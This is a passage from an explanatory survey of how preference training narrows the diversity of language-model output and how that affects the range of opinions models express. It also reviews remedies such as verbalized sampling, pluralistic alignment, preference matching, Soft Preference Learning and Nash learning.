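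The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent in these generated stories as in contemporary novels. It was almost as rare in the web fiction used to pretrain OLMo 3 as in the novels. It appeared more often in the fiction in that model's later training data, but still far less often than in the generated stories. Of roughly 79,000 stories in the later data, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

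Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data can't explain the pattern. A preliminary analysis by Fortier and colleagues also failed to predict a model's most common images from pretraining frequency alone. But the comparison may make the pattern seem more puzzling than it is, because many stories in the later data were fan fiction, presumably written in response to requests for particular characters, and a model could write quite differently when the user specifies nothing.

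Preference training could also produce a jump of this size from a mild preference. If a reference model wrote lighthouse-type stories 3% of the time, raising that share to 88% at β = 0.1 would require a score advantage of about 0.55. Raters would produce that gap by preferring such stories 63% of the time, though this calculation doesn't show that they had that preference. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which are common in the other stories. Training might then favor lighthouse stories mainly because they contain nothing objectionable.

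*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) similarly argues that the training text gives models a tendency to use em dashes and that later training sets the strength of that tendency. Models from different companies use em dashes at very different rates, but one would expect similar rates if the training text alone were responsible.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a reason why preference training would strengthen a base model's habits. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters favor such text even when it is no better, their clicks reward whatever the base model already found most probable. The researchers call this typicality bias and write the reward as

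r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is how good the response really is, the second term measures how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias (a noise term that cancels out is omitted). Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal RLHF policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

If several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the reference model's distribution raised to a power greater than one. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. In the earlier analysis, responses with equal scores kept their proportions from the reference model. Under typicality bias, equally good responses no longer keep those proportions, because raters don't give them equal scores.

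*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They tested whether the more typical response, meaning the one more probable under a large base model, tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. For each standard deviation increase in the difference in typicality, the odds that raters found the more typical response more helpful were 42 to 47% higher.

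The estimate used the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, so 0.57 can't go directly into the exponent, but the odds can be used instead. At β = 0.1, RLHF would raise the odds of 1.42 to the tenth power, giving about 33. If a reference model wrote a familiar and an unusual version equally often, and they differed by one standard deviation in typicality, the tuned model would write the familiar one about 97% of the time.

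Some of the measured preference for typical text may be a preference for better text rather than a bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and a base model will usually give clear, grammatical text a higher probability than muddled text. Matching the pairs on clarity as well as correctness would give a stronger test.

If raters are biased toward text they find comfortable to read, a perfect reward model wouldn't help, because it would learn the bias from their choices. It would also be harder to blame only pretraining or only preference training, since the base model already favors one kind of answer and raters make it more dominant by choosing it.

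### Getting variety back by prompting

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy of the same name, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. In tests on poems, jokes and stories, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the variety score fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO when the researchers asked for one response at a time. With the new prompt, the same tuned model scored about 15%.

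In a simpler test, researchers asked models to name an American state. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave one state per request, it named only a few different states. When it listed states with probabilities, the distribution was much closer to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text (the KL divergence fell from 0.76 to 0.15). The tuned model evidently retained much of this information, just as GPT-4o could estimate how opinions divide without reproducing that division in its own answers.

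Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked for all of them and 77.6% with the original verbalized prompt.

Other prompts have more limited effects. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in several new ways, for instance by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that when they banned the character names a model used most, it began to overuse other names. But they lowered the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3%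 to 0.4% by having the model propose several sets of names with probabilities and then avoiding names that had already appeared often.

These results count against the conclusion by Karouzos and colleagues that changes after training can't solve the problem alone. The change they tested, switching off the Think version's written reasoning, made its answers less accurate but no more varied overall. Asking for several answers at once is a different kind of change, and for some tasks it recovers a good deal of the variety. It helps only users who make that request, unless the company that runs the chatbot builds the request into its product.

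### From metaphors to values

Like raters' tastes in headings, the loss of unusual metaphors matters much less than the loss of opinions. Evidence about stories can show how training concentrates output, but not that opinions have disappeared to the same extent.

The usual measures of diversity also work poorly for opinions. "Eating meat is wrong" and "Eating meat is not wrong" share a topic and most of their words, so an embedding model may rate them as similar although they contradict each other. A model that gives both answers could therefore look repetitive, while one that defends a single verdict in many different ways could look varied.

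Karouzos and colleagues partly dealt with this by adding a classifier that detects whether two responses contradict each other. On prompts from PRISM, which include contested topics, the Think version lost 78% of the base model's variety in meaning, but its responses still contradicted one another more than they agreed. The Instruct version's responses agreed more than they contradicted one another, so the range of positions had narrowed as well as the wording. The researchers couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected several genuine points of view or an inconsistent model.

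Base models strongly prefer some metaphors over others, but they may not have equally strong preferences among opinions. In the survey studies, small base models spread their answers almost evenly, though this may only mean that they didn't understand the question format. Fortier and colleagues tested their "Sure! Happy to help" prompt only on metaphors. Testing it on moral questions would be easy and would show whether base models already associate an assistant's voice with particular opinions.

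Raters may disagree more about values than about metaphors, and reward models seem to handle such disagreement poorly. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgments of each response or pair of responses in a sample. They found that reward models and AI judges matched people's ratings less well when tastes differed, even when the responses were similar in overall quality.

If opinions respond to SFT as metaphors did, adding a few answers expressing an uncommon view would hardly change a model that rarely expressed it before. More data can work, since fine-tuning on thousands of real survey answers brought several models close to the human spread of opinion. But the surveys were multiple-choice, and collecting thousands of people's answers to every moral question users might ask would be much harder. A developer who managed it would also have to keep any later RLHF from narrowing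 the model's opinions again.

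## Whether a model should reflect disagreement, and what that costs

Keeping a model's answers varied takes effort, which is worthwhile only if the model should reflect disagreement. People who think it should often mean different things by this. A chatbot could give different answers to different users, explain several views to everyone, or fit each answer to the user's values. A training method that achieves one can work against another.

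### Four aims

Standard training aims for the one best answer to each request. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three alternatives, which they call forms of pluralism:

- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does.
- Overton pluralism: a single response covers all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
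- Steerable pluralism: the model can answer faithfully from a given perspective, such as a culture or a school of philosophy. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, includes fitting answers to an individual user's values.

Much depends on which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers can add restrictions, such as excluding dangerous answers.

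The table applies the four aims to a factual question, a moral question and a safety question.

| Aim | What is the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is it wrong to eat meat? | How do I make a poisonous gas at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One best answer | Harrisburg | The same top-scored answer for everyone | A refusal every time |
| Answers in proportion | Sometimes Philadelphia | "Yes" to some users, "no" to others | Usually a refusal, occasionally instructions |
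| Range of reasonable views | Harrisburg | The case for each side | A refusal, if the developer excludes dangerous answers |
| Fitted to the user | Harrisburg | The answer that follows from the user's values | A refusal, unless claiming to be a chemist changes it |

Proportional answers make little sense for the factual question. In the earlier example, 65% of people thought Philadelphia was the capital, so a proportional model would give that wrong answer 65% of the time. Xiao and colleagues, who designed a method for matching people's preferences, want models to match them only on prompts with no single correct answer. Somebody has to decide which prompts those are, and people sometimes disagree about that too.

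On the safety question, proportional answers are dangerous. If only 5% of people would give the instructions, a model that answers proportionally has a 92% chance of giving them at least once to a user who asks 50 times. Sorensen and colleagues accept that random variation is undesirable when a developer needs tight control over a model's behavior. They also say developers may need to rule out some perspectives that users could ask a model to adopt.

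The moral question is the only one on which all four aims lead to different behavior, and choosing among them there is partly a moral judgment.

### An answer by lot

Proportional answers can represent a population fairly, but most users ask a question once. Suppose 80% of people think a man should tell his dying friend a painful truth, and 20% think he shouldn't. If many people in his position ask a proportional model, about four in five will get the advice to speak and the rest will get the advice to keep quiet. Each person's advice depends on chance, and none of them learns that people disagree. Someone who asks again the next day may get the opposite advice.

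Answering in proportion also gives fewer users the advice they would favor than always giving the majority's answer. If users divide 80 to 20 as well, a proportional answer matches the user's own view 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, while the majority's answer matches it 80% of the time. Members of the minority get their preferred answer 20% of the time instead of never, but members of the majority, who are four times as numerous, get theirs 80% of the time instead of always. Answers fitted to each user could match everyone's view, but the model would need information about what each user thinks.

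The case for proportional answers is stronger when someone wants many answers at once. A researcher testing a draft survey on a model, or simulating a town meeting, needs answers that vary as people's do. Proportional answers may also benefit society when millions of people consult the same model, because an uncommon view that later proves right would stay in circulation. But if the view is wrong, the users who happen to receive it are worse off.

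The developer must also choose which population's answers the model should match. Sorensen and colleagues raise this question for general chatbots, and note that for many open-ended questions, no data exist on how often people give each answer. A model that matched the population would also express common harmful opinions often, unless the developer first restricted the answers to reasonable ones.

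Tailoring answers to the user avoids the lottery but requires information about the user. If a model knows only that someone is Catholic or from Texas, it may give a stereotyped answer, which Sorensen and colleagues list as a risk of defining perspectives too broadly. The survey experiments described earlier show that models already do this. A user who wants advice may also want to hear a view other than their own.

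### Whether a model should vary its answers at all

A model that has found the best response has no obvious reason to sometimes give a worse one. Variety can still matter, because it can be part of what makes a response good. If a user wants ten business ideas, the tenth is worth less if it repeats an earlier one, so a well-designed reward would already favor different ideas. Keeping the model close to internet text seems an odd way to get variety. On this view, the KL penalty is a practical measure that prevents the model from changing so fast that the reward model can no longer judge its output accurately.

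The opposing argument starts from what a language model is. A model trained to predict text represents a whole range of possible texts, and training purely for reward destroys this range even if the reward is flawless. If every text that mentions Paris earns the same top reward, a model that writes one sentence about Paris forever does as well as any other. The KL penalty prevents this by turning the problem into an update under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

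updated probability ∝ prior probability × strength of the evidence

The optimal RLHF policy has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model's probability as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence. Under this interpretation, the KL penalty is justified in principle, and removing it would be a mistake even with a perfect reward model.

The Bayesian argument gives a reason for a tuned model to keep some of the reference model's variety, but it doesn't determine how much. At β = 0.1, exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the tenth power, as if the evidence in the raters' clicks counted ten times. Bayes' rule alone then produces preference collapse. Someone who wants to protect the minority's answer therefore needs a separate reason to choose a larger β.

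Each side is probably right about a different use of language models. An agent that books flights should book the best one, while a model that predicts what people would write should reproduce the full range of their writing. Even for advice, staying close to human text offers some protection if developers can never give reliable feedback on qualities such as honesty, because a model tuned hard on faulty feedback learns the feedback's errors. This protection matters less to someone who expects feedback to become reliable.

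Moral questions are harder because "best" has no agreed meaning. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules for combining people's utilities, ranging from taking the average to considering only the worst-off person. If one response is worth 9, 9 and 1 to three people and another is worth 5 to each of them, the first has the higher average (6.3 against 5), but the second is better for the worst-off person. A developer who wants the model to concentrate on the best response must first choose such a rule.

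Rewarding variety is also complicated, because a standard reward model scores one response at a time and variety is a property of a set of responses. Rewarding variety across users would require scores that depend on what the chatbot had told other people.

### Several views in one response

A model can answer every user in the same way and still reflect disagreement, if each answer explains more than one view. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that tuning can produce such answers. They put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and sampled five answers per question. GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

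Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model shifted markedly towards presenting both sides, and its position varied less between samples. Its answers to the same question also shared more words (an average similarity of 0.36, compared with 0.17) and were about 11 times as long. By the similarity measure alone, the chat model had lost variety, but a user who read only one of its answers would have seen more views than in one answer from the base model.

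The researchers also looked for useful content that tuning had removed by comparing the chat model's answers with several from the base model and having GPT-4 rate what was missing. Content found only in the base model's answers was usually unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that the apparent loss of diversity comes largely from quality control, along with combining several answers into one.

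This is encouraging about information but weaker evidence about opinions. GPT-4 is also a tuned model and may rate a blunt statement of an unpopular view as unhelpful for being one-sided. The study used two English datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it couldn't detect views missing from the base model.

Pooled scores could produce this shift without anyone intending it, just as they favored the hedged answer in the earlier example, where one camp said yes and the other said no. Sorensen and colleagues expected RLHF to produce Overton pluralism only to the extent that raters prefer it, and warned that people's preference for assertive answers may work against it.

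The finding also affects how to read other measurements. Two responses that both present the two sides of a question agree with each other, so a classifier that detects contradictions between responses will find little variety. In tests by Sorensen and colleagues, tuning moved Llama 2 13B further from Americans' survey answers (from 0.37 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1). Because multiple-choice surveys have the limitation described earlier, these tests can't show whether the model's longer answers also became narrower.

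Presenting both sides can mislead. One question Lake and colleagues used was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and an answer that treats the two sides as equals misrepresents the evidence. Many people may believe dinosaurs were on the ark, so support from "significant swaths of the population" is a poor test of whether an answer to such a question is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they note that models are bad at this.

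Some newer methods train for several views directly. Modular Pluralism (2024) collects responses from separate models trained on different communities' writing, and another model merges them into one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this by itself. Separate community models make it clearer where each view comes from. But Jo (2026) points out in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that Modular Pluralism assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

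### Preference matching

For developers who do want proportional answers, the most direct remedy is to change the objective so that the best policy is the raters' own split. Xiao and colleagues worked out which penalty achieves this. Their preference matching replaces the KL penalty and makes the following as large as possible:

E[r(x, y) − log π(y|x)]

The average of −log π(y|x) is the entropy of the model's output, which is higher the more evenly the model spreads its probability. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, which requires r(x, y) − log π(y|x) to be the same for every response. The policy must therefore be

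π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′))

where the sum runs over all possible responses y′. If raters split 80 to 20 between two responses, so does the model, and the reference model's biases have disappeared from the formula. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty based only on the model's own probabilities does this for every set of scores, apart from versions with extra terms that don't affect the result.

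But the reference model also kept the text readable. OPT-1.3B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,272, so it can produce an enormous number of responses, nearly all of them gibberish. A reward model trained on real text may not score gibberish low enough to keep it out. After preference matching, OPT's text did not read like anything a person would write. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, was 2,343.56, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, with a perplexity of 7.15 against 5.48.

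The researchers then designed a conditional version, which applies the new penalty only to text that is probable enough under the reference model and keeps the usual penalty for the rest. The table shows the settings they used for their main results. Divergence here is the gap between the tuned model's and the reward model's preferences over pairs of responses.

| Model and method | Divergence | Length | Perplexity | Entropy |
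|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard RLHF (β = 1) | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional matching (β = 1) | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard RLHF (β = 0.1) | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional matching (β = 0.1) | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The divergence fell by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. Llama's improvement was smaller at β = 0.1, where standard RLHF already did better and the divergence fell from 1.53 to 1.33.

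The answers also became more than twice as long, and entropy fell, although the method was meant to reward it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the conditional version may draw the model towards responses that were already probable. The answers may have grown longer because every additional token adds a little to the entropy of a whole response, so a bonus for entropy partly rewards length. Neither change suggests that users would see a wider range of opinions.

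### Separating variety from the reference model

The KL penalty combines two quantities, and Slocum and colleagues proposed giving each its own weight:

β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β · H(π) + β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's output. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model writes text that is improbable under the reference model. Standard RLHF gives both the weight β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy a separate weight, α, and maximizes

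E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

When a share p of raters prefers response y to the only alternative, the best policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

Setting α = 1 stops the exaggeration of the majority, and a small β then weakens the reference model's lean. In the earlier drinks example, standard RLHF suggested coffee far too rarely at β = 1 and far too often at β = 0.1. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, Soft Preference Learning would suggest it 55% of the time, close to the 60% of raters who preferred it. (With β = 0, the method becomes preference matching.)

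The same exponent also makes the reference model less effective at suppressing bad text. If a garbled response is a trillion times less probable than a fluent one under the reference model, raising both probabilities to the power 0.1 makes it only about 16 times less probable. Preventing garbled responses then depends almost entirely on the reward model.

Slocum and colleagues got the best results at a middle value of α, and quality fell as α rose further. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with different values of α and compared the results with a standard DPO model sampled at higher temperatures. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity on all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. It also beat several more careful sampling methods on six of the nine. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities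 for each token separately, so errors build up over a long answer. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of whole responses and leaves their order unchanged, and even its most varied models didn't write mostly nonsense.

Variety can also help a model solve problems. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40% use another, a model that concentrates on the more common technique will keep trying it, even on a problem that needs the other. Slocum and colleagues gave models up to 128 attempts at each math problem. Standard DPO was best on easy and medium problems, but on the hard problems in one set, Soft Preference Learning needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved in 128.

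Variety lowers the quality of a single attempt but helps when someone can make many attempts and recognize a correct one. A user with a moral question usually reads one answer and can't check it, so they don't get this benefit.

### Majorities, lotteries and proportional shares

Nash learning does not use scores. The developer trains a model to predict how often people prefer one response to another, then trains two language models against each other, each to produce responses that people would prefer to the other's. The goal is an equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its mix of responses. Because the method compares responses in pairs, it can handle cycles in the group's preferences.

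Liu and colleagues prove that, with no penalty and no ties, the equilibrium mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that the mix then contains at least three responses. A mix of only two can't be an equilibrium, because the model would do better by always giving the one most people prefer.

The equilibrium is approximately the maximal lottery, the voting rule that Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beat B by 1 vote, B beat C by 3 and C beat A by 7. For this cycle, the lottery gives each option a share proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11. Against this mix, every option has an expected margin of zero. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a lottery reflects a lack of consensus better than standard RLHF, which in a symmetric cycle may favor one option because of a random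 difference in the scores.

A lottery still doesn't give proportional representation, because a Condorcet winner gets all the probability. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that when two responses are almost tied, the output can switch entirely from one to the other if a few raters change their minds. This can happen under Nash learning as well as under RLHF without a penalty. If each response's probability matched the share of raters who preferred it, those probabilities would barely change, and a group would gain much less by misreporting its preferences.

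The exact proportional rule, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and gives the response that person likes best. The table compares it with the other two rules in the examples of the five people choosing a color and the 23 voters.

| Group | Standard RLHF, no penalty | Maximal lottery | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, three colors | Red 100% | Blue 100% | Blue 60%, red 40% |
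| 23 voters, three options | C 100% | A 27%, B 64%, C 9% | A 35%, B 39%, C 26% |

Developers can't apply random dictatorship to ordinary preference data. Suppose half of a group ranks three responses ABC and the other half CBA. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody puts B first. If the halves instead rank them BAC and CAB, every pair still splits evenly, but nobody puts A first. No method that uses only the pairwise results can distinguish these groups.

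Kim and colleagues use the pairwise results to work out what share of people could favor each response. Anyone who likes a response best must prefer it to every other one, so the share of people who put it first can't exceed its worst result in any pair. In the color example, blue's worst result is 60%, red's is 40% and green's is 0%. These limits add up to 100%, so they must be the actual shares. For the 23 voters, the limits add up to 126%, so several sets of shares remain possible. The method chooses a policy close to the possible shares and guarantees each group's favorite response at least some fraction of its proportional share. Developers can adjust a setting to move the policy towards the Condorcet winner.

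An advantage of this method is that it doesn't need raters' group labels. But it defines proportionality by first choices alone. In the example of the two camps, its target would be a plain yes half the time, a plain no half the time and never the hedge, even though both camps would much prefer the hedge to the other side's answer.

### Side effects of training on distributions

A developer can also train a model directly on how people's answers divided. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small chat model, on survey results and reduced the average distance between its answers and people's on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Training on one topic also improved the answers on nearly every other topic. Training on politics and COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions. Developers may therefore not need data on every moral question users might ask.

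Jo then trained the same model on open-ended questions from Family Feud, an American game show that surveys 100 people. When asked to name something people read besides books, for example, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. The model improved less on new questions this time, with the average total variation distance falling by 0.07, to 0.67. The side effects were easier to see. When asked for a story, the model stopped too early about a third of the time, and it wrote about a girl in a village more often than before. When asked for a joke, it consistently gave the setup without the punchline, although its jokes had become more varied.

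Other effects were less predictable. The survey-trained model wrote stories and jokes about as well as before, but did worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model trained on Family Feud did better on that test. Jo suggests that survey training may have disturbed how the model chooses between answer letters, and that the game show data contained useful facts about everyday life.

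Family Feud answers are only a few words long, and each training example taught the model to stop after them. Training on any answers this short might have led to unfinished jokes, so it would be a mistake to blame them on diversity itself. A model trained in the same format on only the most popular answer to each question would show whether matching the whole distribution did any additional damage.
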